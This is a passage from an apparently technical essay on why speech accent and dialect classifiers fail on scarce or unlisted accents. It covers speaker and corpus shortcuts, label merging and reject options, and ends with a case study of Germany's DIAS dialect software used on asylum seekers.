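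Repeating each of the 25 recordings 40 times makes a set of 1,000 but doesn't change their average, and recall stays at 50%. Weighting each recording 40 times as heavily has the same effect. Shifting the threshold helps more, since it can bring both recalls to 76%, but reaching 84% requires recordings of new speakers.

Real networks show the same problems. Zhu and colleagues trained an image classifier on a collection with many rare classes and found that it made more errors on those classes even on the training images. Recall also dropped more for the rare classes on new images, to nearly half its training value. The derivation behind logit adjustment in effect assumes unlimited data, and the standard strength of 1 did not give the best average recall on most of the datasets Zhu and colleagues tried. The derivation also assumes that each class looks the same in training and in use. *Long-Tail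 Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) questions this for rare classes, whose few training examples may not resemble the test examples.

Estimation error matters for transcription too. A transcription system outputs words rather than regions, so it has no class prior over regions for logit adjustment to remove. But it can still have too few examples of a region's vowels to recognise words that contain them.

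### Learning from one's own group and from everyone

A Welsh speaker's results may improve when developers add Welsh recordings, but also when they add recordings of anyone else. *Representation Matters* models this with a learning curve for each group g:

error for g ≈ a / n_g^p + b / n^q + c

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group, n is the number from everyone, and the other letters are constants to fit. The first term shrinks only when the group's own data grows, while the second shrinks when anyone's data does. The last term, c, is the error that remains no matter how much data there is. For a transcription system, the first term might reflect errors in learning how Welsh speakers pronounce English words, and the second might reflect errors in learning how those words fit together.

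The fitted curves varied a lot across the five datasets, none of which contained speech. When the task was to classify pictures of animals and vehicles, other groups' data had almost no effect on a group's error. For animals, the exponent p was about 0.47, so doubling the number of animal pictures would remove 28% of the error due to scarcity. For skin images of patients aged 55 and over, p was 0.20, and doubling would remove only 13%. For book reviews, the total amount of data affected a group's error more than the amount from that group. These figures are rough because many combinations of constants fitted the data about equally well.

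In the same experiments, weighting by group helped most when a group had almost no training data, but it never helped as much as improving the training set's composition. It made little difference on two datasets and increased the error on book reviews. Large weights also make results unstable. If a group makes up 20% of the population and 1% of the corpus, each of its recordings gets a weight of 20, so one mislabelled or untypical speaker counts as 20 speakers.

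*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* offers a way to predict whether a model's accuracy on a group will depend on how much of the training data comes from that group. In one experiment, a network learned to tell even digits from odd ones. Changing the proportion of red and green digits in the training data made almost no difference to accuracy on either colour, but when digits under five became scarce, accuracy on them dropped sharply. The network has to tell digits apart to do the task, but it can ignore their colour. A chest X-ray model did as well on older patients when it was trained without any images of them, while a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from a source missing from its training data.

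Regional pronunciation seems closer to the digits than to the colours. A transcription system has to handle a region's vowels to get the words right, and the speech encoders in Perez-Toro and colleagues' German study distinguished regions well above chance. This suggests that each region's share of the training data matters for transcription, but the experiments behind the prediction used only images and text.

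### Bias, variance and noise

More data can't remove every gap between groups. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's average error into three parts:

error for g = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the error that even the best possible classifier would make from the same inputs. Bias and variance are defined by training the same kind of model many times on different random samples and taking a majority vote for each recording. Bias is the error that arises when the vote differs from the best possible answer. Variance is the effect on the error when single models differ from the vote. It can also lower the error, because a model that differs from a wrong vote may be right. The gap in error between two groups is the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance.

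More examples reduce variance, a more flexible model reduces bias, and noise falls only if the model gets more information about each case. For accents, this could mean longer clips, since two seconds of speech may contain none of the vowels that distinguish two neighbouring regions. In the one-measurement example, the 16% error at equal priors is all noise, because the two curves overlap.

The split depends on what "best possible" means. If the goal is overall accuracy, the best classifier uses the 1.47 threshold, and the 68% of rare speakers it misses also count as noise. More data in the same proportions won't help those speakers, but changing the threshold will help most of them.

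Chen and colleagues tested their approach on census, hospital and book-review data. The models that predicted who earned over $50,000 missed high-earning women more often than high-earning men. The gap shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, with no special effort to recruit women. The fitted curves suggest that a gap of about four percentage points would remain with unlimited data.

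The hospital results show that smaller groups don't always have higher error rates. In predicting deaths among 25,879 intensive-care patients, the model did best on Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the total, compared with 70.8% for White patients.

### Arabic dialects

ADI-17, a collection of YouTube speech in 17 national dialects of Arabic, covers those dialects very unevenly. Over half of its 3,033 training hours come from Iraq, Egypt and Mauritania, and Iraqi has 31 times as many hours as Jordanian. By utterances, the ratio is 53 to 1 (291,123 Iraqi and 5,514 Jordanian), according to *Transformer-based Arabic Dialect Identification* (2020).

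In *ADI-20*, Elleuch, Mdhaffar and colleagues (2025) tested how much of this data a classifier needs. They cut the training set to 10, 25 or 53 hours per dialect and trained classifiers on three sizes of Whisper encoder. The scores below are weighted F1, the average of the dialects' F1 scores weighted by each dialect's share of the test set.

| Training data | Share of full set | Whisper small | Whisper medium | Whisper large |
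|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours per dialect | 5.6% | 89.5 | 92.9 | 93.0 |
| 25 hours per dialect | 14% | 92.9 | 94.1 | 93.9 |
| 53 hours per dialect | about 30% | 94.4 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| Full set | 100% | 93.8 | 95.5 | 95.7 |

With 53 hours per dialect, the medium and large models came within half a point of their full-set scores, and the small model slightly exceeded its own. Increasing the data from 10 to 53 hours per dialect raised scores by two to five points, while the remaining 70% of the data added almost nothing, which is the pattern of a flattening learning curve. The small model's result would also make sense if a skewed prior was holding it back, but the experiment can't confirm that.

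Elleuch and colleagues had less than 53 hours each of Jordanian and Sudanese, so they added newly collected speech to the balanced sets that wasn't in the full set. The improvement could come from these new recordings rather than from the balance. They also give no scores for individual dialects. The test set has about two hours of each dialect, so a ten-point rise in the F1 for Jordanian would raise the average by only 0.6, the same as the small model's entire gain, and a similar fall would be just as hard to detect.

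They also built a larger collection, ADI-20, which adds Tunisian, Bahraini and Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written standard. It has 3,556 hours, with at least 53 hours for each of its 20 varieties. The best model was trained on 53 hours of each variety and scored 94.8 on the new test set. Elleuch's team later chose the same balanced 1,060-hour set for a competition entry described in *ELYADATA & LIA at NADI 2025* (2025).

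Even with balanced data, the classifiers confused neighbouring dialects, mistaking Jordanian for Lebanese, Palestinian or Syrian, and Bahraini for Emirati or Qatari. These dialects are similar, so some of the errors are probably noise that more hours of audio would not fix. On television dramas from a separate corpus, the best model's score fell to 62.7, and Jordanian caused the most errors. A large model trained on the full ADI-17 set scored 58.9 on the same dramas. The better model had balanced data, but also more dialects and artificially varied audio, so the difference is weak evidence about the effect of balance alone.

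### A scarce accent with a high score

A classifier can also perform well on a scarce accent. In *Beyond Controllability*, Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a classifier to check whether synthetic voices had the English accent a user requested. They trained it on six broad accents, used inverse-frequency weighting to offset the imbalance between them, and tested it on speakers who were not in the training data.

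| Accent | Training speakers | Training hours | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North American | 4,350 | 58.6 | 0.881 |
| British | 1,410 | 29.0 | 0.825 |
| South Asian | 1,221 | 24.8 | 0.918 |
| Oceanian | 548 | 20.6 | 0.873 |
| South African | 313 | 15.4 | 0.871 |
| Germanic | 109 | 3.5 | 0.887 |

Germanic English had about an eighth as many hours as British English but the second-highest score, while British English had the lowest, so scarcity alone doesn't determine the score. A German or Dutch accent in English may be easier to tell from the other five than British English is from Australian. The weighting probably helped too, although Lin, Dong and colleagues don't report results without it.

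The source of the recordings could also explain the Germanic score. Of the 1,799 Germanic training clips, 999 came from recordings of the European Parliament, and no other accent had clips from there. The classifier could have learned to recognise the parliament's microphones and style of speech, which would raise the Germanic score on a test set drawn from the same sources.

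## Why many recordings of few speakers are not enough

The Germanic clips from the European Parliament shared microphones and a formal style as well as an accent. One person's recordings share even more, since they have the same voice and usually the same microphone and room. A classifier can learn any of these instead of the accent. Total hours are therefore a poor measure of how well a corpus covers a region, because one person talking for an hour counts as much as sixty people talking for a minute each.

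In the earlier example of estimation error, every recording came from a different speaker. When speakers contribute several recordings each, the uncertainty about an accent's centre has two parts:

variance of the estimate = B / S + W / (S × m)

If an accent is represented by S speakers with m recordings each, the variance of an average over those recordings is B/S + W/(Sm), where B is the variance between speakers and W is the variance among one speaker's recordings. Recording the same people for longer increases m, which shrinks only the second term. L2-ARCTIC has roughly 4,400 recordings for each first language, all from four people. If B and W are equal, those recordings estimate the accent's average about as precisely as eight recordings would if each came from a different person.

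### Voices as a shortcut

Most people speak only one dialect natively, so each speaker in a dialect corpus usually has only one label. Abdullah, Baas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Voice Conversion Improves Cross-Domain Robustness for Spoken Arabic Dialect Identification* that a network can then get the training answers right just by recognising the speakers. They used voice conversion to test whether networks do this. Voice conversion makes a recording sound like a different speaker but keeps the words and most of the pronunciation.

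The experiment started with 54 hours of Arabic television speech in five classes: four regional dialects and Modern Standard Arabic. In one version of the training data, all five classes shared the same 12 converted voices. In the other, each class had its own 12 voices. The test recordings used the speakers' natural voices.

| Training speech | Accuracy on television speech | Accuracy on radio, talks, dramas and theatre |
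|---|---|---|
| Natural voices | 75.9% | 59.6% |
| Converted, same voices for every class | 83.4% | 76.6% |
| Converted, separate voices for each class | 27.3% | 24.3% |

Guessing would score about 20%, so the classifier trained on separate voices for each dialect learned almost nothing useful about dialect, although its training data came from the same recordings. This condition is harsher than a natural corpus, which has far more than 12 voices per dialect. It shows that networks will use voice as a shortcut to the label, but not how often they do so in ordinary training. The shared-voice result is better evidence of that, because training that broke the link between voice and label beat training on natural speech by 7 points on television and 17 points elsewhere.

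### Testing on new speakers

A test that includes the training speakers can't detect this shortcut. He and Beigi reproduced a public accent classifier built on DistilHuBERT, a compressed version of HuBERT, and trained on L2-ARCTIC. It identifies a speaker's first language from six options, so random guessing would be right about 17% of the time.

| Training on L2-ARCTIC | Test recordings | Accuracy |
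|---|---|---|
| Speakers shared with the test | L2-ARCTIC | 99.76% |
| Speaker-disjoint | L2-ARCTIC | 81.4% |
| Speakers shared with the test | Outside corpora | 44.5% |

The speaker-disjoint accuracy, averaged over four runs, is still far above guessing, so the model learned something from three speakers per group that carried over to a fourth. The result also depended on who the fourth speaker was. In a second round of training, accuracy ranged from 74.6% to 86.2% across the four runs.

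The fall from 81.4% to 44.5% doesn't isolate the effect of changing corpus, because the 44.5% came from the model whose training and test sets shared speakers. But one of the speaker-disjoint models scored only 42% on a separate set of outside recordings, so a cross-corpus test is still needed even when a model has been tested on new speakers.

Larger corpora can have the same flaw. In *AccentBox*, Zhong, Richmond and colleagues (2024) inspected the code behind the CommonAccent benchmark and found speakers who appeared in both its training and test sets. They rebuilt the benchmark from a newer release of Common Voice, with 13 accents and at most 30 training recordings per speaker. The standard model scored 96% on speakers it had trained on and 43% on new ones, so the cap did not stop it from memorising voices.

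Zhong and colleagues then made five changes, including choosing between versions of the model by their results on new speakers and penalising the model for keeping information that identifies the speaker. Accuracy on new speakers rose to 56%, while accuracy on familiar ones fell to 62%. Testing only on familiar speakers would have made the changes look harmful.

Bakari, Le Blouch and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Accent Identification via Voice Conversion and Non-Timbral Embeddings*, raised the score on the same benchmark from 56% to 66% by adding two voice-converted copies of each training recording. Adding a second set of copies, made with a different conversion system, didn't raise it further. They also reached 66% without conversion by using input features designed to exclude vocal timbre, and adding converted copies to those features didn't help. The two methods probably fix the same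 problem. Conversion changes the voice but keeps the original speaker's vowels, so it can keep a classifier from linking particular voices to accent labels, but it can't supply the pronunciations of speakers who were never recorded.

Even with hundreds of speakers, a classifier's score depends on which speakers are used for testing. In *Improving Low-Resource Dialect Classification Using Retrieval-based Voice Conversion*, Fischbach, Karimi and colleagues (2025) classified 574 German speakers into 20 dialects, some with as few as three speakers. They repeated the experiment with 250 random splits of the speakers. The average F1, weighted by class size, was 0.40 ± 0.04, so a single split could easily have made the classifier look several points better or worse than it was.

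The results by age also loosely fit the view that the number of speakers matters more than the hours of speech. The middle-aged group had more speakers than the oldest group (237 against 198) but less speech (16.7 hours against 17.9). The classifier did slightly better on the middle-aged group (0.35 against 0.32), but differences in dialect between the groups could also explain this.

### More speakers or more hours?

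In *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness*, Yong, Pratap and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of speaker count on transcription from the effect of the amount of speech. They took one model pretrained on many languages, trained it further on small amounts of transcribed speech, and tested it on accents missing from that speech. For English, the training speakers were American and the test speakers were native speakers of six other languages. For Spanish, the training speakers were Mexican and the test speakers came from four regions of Spain. For Mandarin, the training speakers came from Anhui province and the test speakers from seven other provinces.

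The comparison below uses the character error rate, which is calculated like the word error rate but on characters. The total amount of speech is fixed for each language, so more speakers means less speech from each speaker.

| Language | Training speech | 5 speakers | 10 speakers | 15 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 hours | 17.3% | 15.9% | 15.7% |
| Spanish | 5 hours | 7.8% | 7.5% | 7.2% |
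| Mandarin | 2.5 hours | 60.3% | 51.6% | 39.9% |

Tripling the number of speakers cut errors by 9% in English, 8% in Spanish and 34% in Mandarin. In English, most of the gain came from the first few extra speakers. In Mandarin, the error rates were so high that the model was barely usable with this little data. With five hours of Mandarin speech, going from the fewest speakers to the most helped much less, lowering the error rate from 23.1% to 21.3%.

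Yong and colleagues trained on speech from a single American, increasing the amount to as much as 40 hours. Errors on other American speakers kept falling, but errors on the non-native accents stayed at about 20%. Training on five hours in total from 15 Americans reduced errors on the non-native accents to 15.6%.

When there were several speakers, recording each one for longer reduced errors on the unseen accents, even with no new speakers added. In English and Spanish, the extra hours helped more when they came from more people. A project that has already recruited its speakers should record them for as long as it can, but if it has to choose between longer recordings and more speakers, adding speakers is the better use of the time.

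Yong and colleagues also varied the number of accents in the training data by replacing up to four of the 15 or 20 speakers with people who had other accents, one person per accent. They found little benefit. English and Spanish errors fell at first and then rose, while Mandarin errors did not fall. They conclude that accent variety may matter less than people had thought.

The experiment doesn't show that a developer can serve Hindi speakers of English without recording any. It included only one speaker each of Irish, British, Canadian and New Zealand English, too few to represent those accents, and the test included none of those accents. It also concerns transcription, where the model has no accent label to associate with a voice. An accent classifier needs speakers from every region it has to identify, and having few speakers per region should hurt it more, because it can learn to recognize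 their individual voices instead of their accents.

### When the corpus stands in for the region

Adding speakers doesn't help much if all the Welsh speakers come from one corpus and all the Scottish speakers from another. The classifier can then separate the two labels by background hiss, loudness or file compression. Testing on speakers who weren't in the training data won't reveal this if they come from the same two corpora, because their recordings will have the same differences.

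Studies of medical speech show how strong these cues can be. In *All I Hear is Noise*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) took recordings of people who stutter, made either in a clinic or at University College London, and removed the parts in which software detected speech. From the remaining near-silence, a classifier identified the recording site for new speakers with an F1 of 0.89, slightly better than its 0.85 on the full recordings. After noise reduction, the score on the silences fell to 0.66, so the background noise probably contained much of the information about the site. Silences in other corpora were less informative. In a set of smartphone recordings of people with and without Parkinson's disease, the same features scored 0.74 on full recordings but only 0.46 on the silences.

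Language identifiers have a similar weakness. *Cross-Corpora Language Recognition* (2021) compared three collections of speech in Indian languages, and models trained on one did far worse on the others. *An Overview of Indian Spoken Language Recognition from Machine Learning Perspective* (2022) describes their scores on the other collections as close to chance. Processing that removed differences in channel and background noise improved those scores substantially, so the poor results were at least partly due to recording conditions rather than the languages themselves.

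He and Beigi ran into the same problem when they tried to improve their classifier with outside recordings. Models trained only on outside corpora did very well on outside recordings but scored below 17% on L2-ARCTIC, no better than guessing. He and Beigi then added 3,000 clips of British English and 3,000 of Singaporean English to L2-ARCTIC, as two extra labels. In the two runs they completed, accuracy on new L2-ARCTIC speakers rose by less than two points. Accuracy on the separate set of outside recordings rose from 42% to 68%, but they report that comparison for only one run. If that set included British and Singaporean clips, the original six-label model could not have labeled them correctly, and some of the gain came from adding the two labels.

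More worryingly, on a different group of outside clips, the six-label model scored 71% and the eight-label model under 4%. He and Beigi warn that these scores aren't directly comparable, because the labels and the mix of test clips differ, but random guessing among eight labels would score 12.5%. The eight-label model probably did so badly because its British and Singaporean training clips came from outside corpora, while those for the other six accents came from L2-ARCTIC. A model could do very well in training by labelling everything unlike L2-ARCTIC as British or Singaporean, but it would then mislabel a Korean speaker from another corpus. The extra clips also added no new voices to the original six accents, which still had three training speakers each.

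He and Beigi tried to get more speakers by pseudo-labelling. A trained "teacher" model labelled outside recordings, they kept up to 500 per label for which it was at least 95% confident, and a "student" model trained on these along with the original data. Both students did worse than their teachers:

| Model | New L2-ARCTIC speakers | Separate outside set |
|---|---|---|
| Six-label teacher | 86.2% | 42% |
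| Six-label student | 83.0% | 38% |
| Eight-label teacher | 87.9% | 68% |
| Eight-label student | 85.0% | 58% |

The method added new speakers, but their labels came from a model trained on few speakers. The six-label teacher had to label every British speaker with one of six foreign accents, and the eight-label teacher's high-confidence predictions were mostly "British" or "Singaporean". A high confidence score is little protection against wrong labels, because a model that relies on the wrong cue can still produce very high scores.

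*NADI 2026* (Sullivan, Talafha and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar fall in scores from an Arabic dialect identification competition. The organisers' baseline, trained on part of ADI-20, scored 81.2% on recordings similar to its training data and 28.7% on newly collected speech from 18 cities in six countries. The best entry reached 56.2%. The new test changed the speakers, recording conditions and cities together, so it can't separate their effects, but it does give a realistic idea of how a classifier performs on speech from outside its training corpus.

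### Making the corpora look alike

Tseng and colleagues designed AccentCL, their classifier of five broad English accents, to limit both kinds of shortcut. They capped each speaker at 50 recordings and each accent at 50,000, and drew each accent's recordings from all the corpora that contained it. They also added a training penalty for differences between corpora:

alignment penalty = average of ‖(mean vector for accent a in corpus c) − (mean vector for accent a)‖²

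The average covers every combination of accent and corpus in the current training batch. If Indian English from one corpus produces different vectors from Indian English in another, the penalty pushes the two groups together, which tends to make the vectors depend less on the microphone. The calculation needs at least two corpora for the same accent. If an accent appears in only one corpus, the penalty has no effect on it, and there is no way to tell from the data which sounds come from the accent and which come from the corpus.

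To see what each part contributed, Tseng and colleagues removed the alignment penalty, the logit adjustment that offsets unequal class sizes, or both. They tested each version on their full test set and on the portion from two archives that supplied no training data.

| Version | Balanced accuracy, unseen sources | Balanced accuracy, full test set |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 79.6% | 77.1% |
| No logit adjustment | 77.6% | 76.0% |
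| No alignment | 72.8% | 77.7% |
| Neither | 65.1% | 76.0% |

On unseen sources, removing alignment lowered the score by almost seven points, and removing both parts lowered it by more than fourteen. On the full test set, the four versions scored within two points of each other and the one without alignment scored highest, so a team that tested only on that set would have had no reason to keep the penalty.

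All these results come from a single random seed, the number that fixes the model's starting weights and the order of its training examples. Another seed could easily reverse differences of a point or two. The fourteen-point drop is much less likely to be luck, but without repeated runs nobody can say how much of the drop is due to chance. Tseng and colleagues didn't test the cap on recordings separately, so its contribution is unknown. Plots of the model's vectors still showed some grouping by corpus after alignment.

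### What to count

The number of speakers in each region is the most useful figure to report beside the hours, but it can mislead if a few people do most of the talking. An effective number of speakers corrects for this:

effective speakers = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_S²)

Each p is one person's share of the region's recordings. If ten Welsh speakers contribute equally, the effective number of speakers is ten. If one of them supplies 91% of the recordings and the other nine supply 1% each, the effective number is 1.2. The formula treats all speakers as equally different from one another, so ten members of one family get the same result as ten unrelated people with the same shares.

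Places should be counted separately from speakers, because a label such as "Egyptian" or "Welsh" can cover many local accents. Sullivan and colleagues note that even the official list of 28 Arabic varieties understates the differences between cities and between urban and rural areas. A hundred speakers from Cairo cover that city well, but a classifier trained on them may perform poorly on someone from Aswan.

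The best way to count recording conditions is in a grid with regions as rows, sources as columns and the number of speakers in each cell. A source is a combination of equipment, setting and speaking style, so one corpus may contain several. If all of a region's speakers come from one source, the classifier may be learning to recognize the source instead of the accent. More hours from that source would make the region look better covered without making the accent any easier to separate from the recording conditions. Even a modest number of speakers from another source would help the model distinguish the two.

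## Speakers whose region has no label

Counting speakers by region requires a list of regions, and that list often depends on which recordings are available. When developers have only a few recordings of an accent, they tend to merge it with a neighbouring one, put it under "Other", or leave it out. The classifier can then give speakers with that accent only a vague or wrong label.

### Labels that follow the recordings

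Voxlect, Feng and colleagues' benchmark of dialect classifiers, has five labels for German: North Rhine-Westphalia, the rest of Germany, Switzerland, Austria, and other German speakers. North Rhine-Westphalia is one of sixteen German states, but it has its own label because Common Voice, the source of the German data, had so many recordings from there. People from Hamburg and Munich share a label, although they sound very different. The best model reached a macro-F1 of 0.906 on the five labels, but that score doesn't measure whether it could distinguish a Bavarian from a Saxon.

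Scarce data led to several mergers in other languages:

| Classifier | Label | Speakers it combines |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | Northern, Central, Southern | People from many different cities in each zone |
| French | Switzerland/Belgium/Germany | French speakers in three countries |
| Mandarin | Mandarin | Speakers of Standard, Beijing and Northeastern Mandarin |
| English | Other | Speakers of Finnish and related first languages, and people from Africa outside South Africa |

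The Mandarin merger also has a linguistic justification, since speakers of the three varieties understand one another. The English "Other" label has no such justification and groups Finns with Nigerians only because the corpora contain little speech from either group. These speakers have no common accent for the model to learn, so it learns the accents of whoever is in the training data, and a Kenyan's accent may resemble none of them.

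Other systems may also work poorly for speakers in such a category. When Feng and colleagues compared transcription errors across four groups of German speakers, the group labeled "Other" had the highest word error rate. A developer who wanted to fix this would not know from the label whose speech to record.

The Brazilian Portuguese classifier has labels only for São Paulo, Minas Gerais and Recife, so any label it gives a speaker from Rio de Janeiro will be wrong. For Spanish, Feng and colleagues removed the Colombian speakers from one corpus because Colombian speech overlaps with two of their labels, "Central America and the Caribbean" and "Andean-Pacific". Removing them makes the training data cleaner but also takes hard cases out of the test. A Colombian who uses the classifier will still get one of the six Spanish labels.

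Even without those Colombians, the classifier labelled 16.2% of the Central American and Caribbean recordings as Andean-Pacific. In Chinese, the most common confusion was between the neighbouring varieties Zhongyuan and Ji-Lu Mandarin, at 21.3%. The classifier for Indian languages labelled 17.1% of Urdu clips as Hindi and 12.5% of Hindi clips as Urdu, which is unsurprising because the two are very similar in everyday speech.

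Feng and colleagues conclude that errors follow geography, and point out that the model rarely confuses distant varieties such as Cantonese and Mandarin. But the Cantonese recordings came from Common Voice and the Mandarin ones from another corpus, KeSpeech, so the model could have told them apart by recording conditions. Indian English, which also came from a different corpus than the other Indian languages, had 100% recall.

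### Merging dialects

Bystrich, Hamm and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Identify Spoken Dialects like a Linguist?*, started with eight Swiss German dialects and ended with two classes. They trained a HuBERT classifier on STT4SG-350, the regionally balanced Swiss corpus, and tested it on 80 clips from SwissDial, which has one speaker for each of eight dialects. The two corpora used different regions. STT4SG-350 has no label for Aargau, for example, so they created one from speakers in that canton whose recordings carried other regional labels.

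With eight labels, the classifier got 26% of the clips right, compared with 12.5% for guessing. With two labels, High Alemannic and Highest Alemannic, it got 66% right, compared with 50% for guessing. That is 16% of the way from guessing to a perfect score in the first test and 33% in the second, so the improvement doesn't come only from guessing being easier with two labels. But with 80 clips, either accuracy could be off by about ten points, and all 40 Highest Alemannic clips came from one speaker from Valais.

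Bystrich and colleagues combined Zurich, Aargau and Lucerne into High Alemannic and used Valais and part of central Switzerland for Highest Alemannic. They dropped Bern, Basel, Grisons and St. Gallen, mostly because these areas overlap a dialect boundary or a transition zone. Starting with clear cases is sensible when testing whether a method works at all. But if someone used this classifier on the Swiss public, it would have to label every speaker from Bern as either High or Highest Alemannic.

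The case for merging is that a broad class has more speakers for training and testing. Neighbouring dialects also blend into one another, so narrow labels can be more precise than anyone could justify. Markl and Lai, in *Everyone has an accent*, argue that the way people speak is partly a matter of identity, which limits how definitively anyone can label accents.

Grouping speakers with different backgrounds can hide a lot of variation. Suppose a classifier has 90% recall on "Germany outside North Rhine-Westphalia". It could have 95% recall for four-fifths of those speakers and 70% for the remaining fifth, who might all be Bavarian. If the corpus records only the merged label, nobody can detect this difference. Developers can avoid the problem by training on broad labels but keeping each speaker's original place name, so they can still check recall for each place. Merging is then a good choice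 when users only need the broad answer.

### Closed lists and the option to reject

A classifier with a closed list assigns one of its labels to every speaker, including those from regions not on the list. The softmax function makes this hard to notice because its output depends only on the differences between scores. In the earlier example, scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 gave "Scottish" a probability of 66%, and scores of −5.0, −6.0 and −6.9 would give the same probability. A speaker from Jamaica might fit the Scottish, Irish and Welsh labels badly and still be labelled Scottish with a probability of 66%.

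A reject option lets the system answer "none of these" or "not sure". Bystrich and colleagues gave this option to a linguist on their team, who worked from automatic phonetic transcripts of the 80 clips. The linguist chose a dialect for 58 clips and was right on 81% of those. Deciding the other 22 by coin toss would have given an expected accuracy of 72.5% over all 80. Declining to answer made the answers more reliable but left more than a quarter of the clips unlabelled. They also considered letting a language model abstain, but early tests suggested that this could make its results worse.

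The simplest automatic rule is to reject any recording whose top probability is below a cut-off, such as the 0.7 that Feng and colleagues used. This rule can affect groups very unequally. In the earlier example with one measurement and a 95-to-5 prior, a 0.7 cut-off would reject 30% of speakers with the rare accent and only 2% of those with the common one. It would still label 52% of speakers with the rare accent as having the common one. If rejected speakers have to wait for a human expert, speakers with the rare accent would wait far more often.

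This rule can also fail completely on an accent missing from the training data. In that example, the common accent averages −1 and the rare one +1. If speakers of a missing third accent average −4, the classifier will assign a typical one a probability of more than 99.99% of having the common accent. This probability compares only how well the two labeled accents fit, and −4 is closer to −1 than to +1.

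A better check for this case is whether the recording is typical of any listed accent. Only about one in 740 speakers with the common accent would measure −4 or lower, so the system could flag the recording as unfamiliar. It would also flag a few unusual speakers of the common accent. But it would miss an unlisted accent that averages 0, because many speakers of both listed accents produce that value.

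### Germany's dialect test for asylum seekers

Since 2017, Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) has used a dialect classifier called DIAS to help check where asylum seekers come from. Germany has used human language analysis for this purpose since the 1990s, according to DW's *Speech software to test refugees' claims of origin* (2017). The government introduced the software after large numbers of people arrived in 2015 and 2016, and after a scandal over a German far-right extremist who had received protection while posing as a Syrian.

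Juliane Beck describes the current procedure in Verfassungsblog's *Where Are You Really From?* (2026). BAMF uses the test on applicants over 14 who have no identity documents or whose documents look doubtful. An official dials an internal number, and the applicant spends two or three minutes describing a picture over the phone in their mother tongue. The software analyses pronunciation, the frequency of different speech sounds, and syntax, and reports a probability for each dialect, such as 85% Gulf Arabic, 10% Levantine and 5% Maghrebi.

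The official can use this report to prepare questions for the asylum hearing. According to BAMF's *Tutorial DIAS 3.1* (2022), staff no longer have to import the report into the case file by hand.

The most detailed public figures come from the Bundesregierung's *Einsatz von Dialekterkennungssoftware im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*, the federal government's answer to questions from members of parliament in August 2022. BAMF ran 15,052 tests in 2021, more than half of them on Syrians. The answer gives the number of training recordings for each label:

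| Label | Training recordings |
|---|---|
| Levantine Arabic | 6,680 |
| Pashto | 5,404 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1,968 |
| Maghrebi Arabic | 1,823 |
| Gulf Arabic | 1,812 |
| Farsi (Iranian Persian) | 1,759 |
| Iraqi Arabic | 1,158 |
| Dari (Afghan Persian) | 614 |

Most of these came from the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania, and a small part came from the crowdsourcing company Clickworker. BAMF added its own anonymised Arabic samples. The figures don't include hours or numbers of speakers, so it is hard to judge from them how well the data cover each region.

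BAMF added Pashto, Dari and Farsi to its software in July 2022 and stopped using Pashto in April 2023. Beck does not say why Pashto was dropped. Pashto had more recordings than any label except Levantine Arabic, but the software recognised it only 77.7% of the time, so a shortage of recordings was probably not the main problem. The software recognised Dari and Farsi, taken together, 73% of the time.

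AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF's controversial dialect recognition software* quotes the consortium's director, Mark Liberman, as calling it "probably pretty much hopeless" to draw clear lines between Persian, Dari and Pashto, though he stressed that he was no expert on these languages. His doubt makes more sense for Farsi and Dari, which are both forms of Persian, than for Pashto, which is a separate language.

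DIAS has a partial reject option. Its supplier also provided background models for 19 other languages, so DIAS can recognise a Turkish speaker as Turkish instead of choosing the nearest Arabic dialect, and a German posing as a Syrian should be easy to catch. But in 2022 none of the 19 was Kurdish, Berber or Somali. The government was planning a Kurdish model then, but Beck's 2026 list of supported languages still doesn't include one.

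BAMF says it avoids the problem of missing labels by using DIAS only on people who speak a dialect the software covers. Beck objects that this is circular, because officials who already knew an applicant's dialect wouldn't need the test.

### What the recognition rate leaves out

According to the government's answer, the recognition rate for Arabic was about 80% from 2017 to 2020 and about 85% after BAMF first trained the models itself in 2021. Manzotti reports 87% for 2023 in *A European language detection software to determine asylum seekers' country of origin*, while Beck reports that BAMF claimed "up to 85%" in 2026.

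None of these sources gives a rate for each Arabic dialect. Asked for error rates by dialect, the government replied that it had no error rate in that sense and that BAMF measures Arabic recognition in overall tests. The overall rate therefore depends on the mix of dialects in those tests. If the tests had the same mix as the training data, Iraqi would make up only 9% of the Arabic recordings. The software could then misidentify every Iraqi speaker and still score 85% overall if it identified 93% of the others correctly. The published rate doesn't rule out this extreme case.

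The nearest thing to a breakdown is the share of reports that did not support the applicant's claimed origin. It covers people applying in person for the first time, without a passport or a substitute:

| Nationality | 2020 | 2021 | First half of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | 10.9% | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Iraq | 12.9% | 11.6% | 15.1% |
| Syria | 27.0% | 30.9% | 29.3% |
| Egypt | 18.2% | 33.3% | 40.6% |
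| Sudan | 36.0% | 46.2% | 70.6% |
| Yemen | Under 10 cases | 8.7% | 72.2% |

Sudan and Yemen stand out in 2022, and neither has its own label, which is what we would expect if missing labels were causing errors. The classifier can only label a Sudanese applicant's speech as Egyptian, Gulf or another listed variety, and the government doesn't say which of these would support a claim to come from Sudan.

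But the evidence is weak, because the 2022 percentages could come from as few as 17 Sudanese and 18 Yemeni cases, and Yemen had one of the lower figures only a year earlier. Training coverage doesn't explain the Syrian results either. Levantine Arabic had by far the most training recordings, yet almost a third of the reports on Syrians failed to support their claims. Some of these applicants may have been Kurdish speakers or come from eastern Syria, where many dialects are closer to Iraqi Arabic.

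Others may have been lying, so these figures are not error rates. Someone inventing a nationality has more reason to choose Syria than Morocco. In 2024, BAMF gave some form of protection in 83% of its decisions on Syrians and under 4% of those on Moroccans, according to the Bundesregierung's *Ergänzende Informationen zur Asylstatistik für das Jahr 2024* (2025). To separate false claims from software errors, BAMF would have to test DIAS on people whose origin it knew and publish the results for each dialect.

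### When most applicants tell the truth

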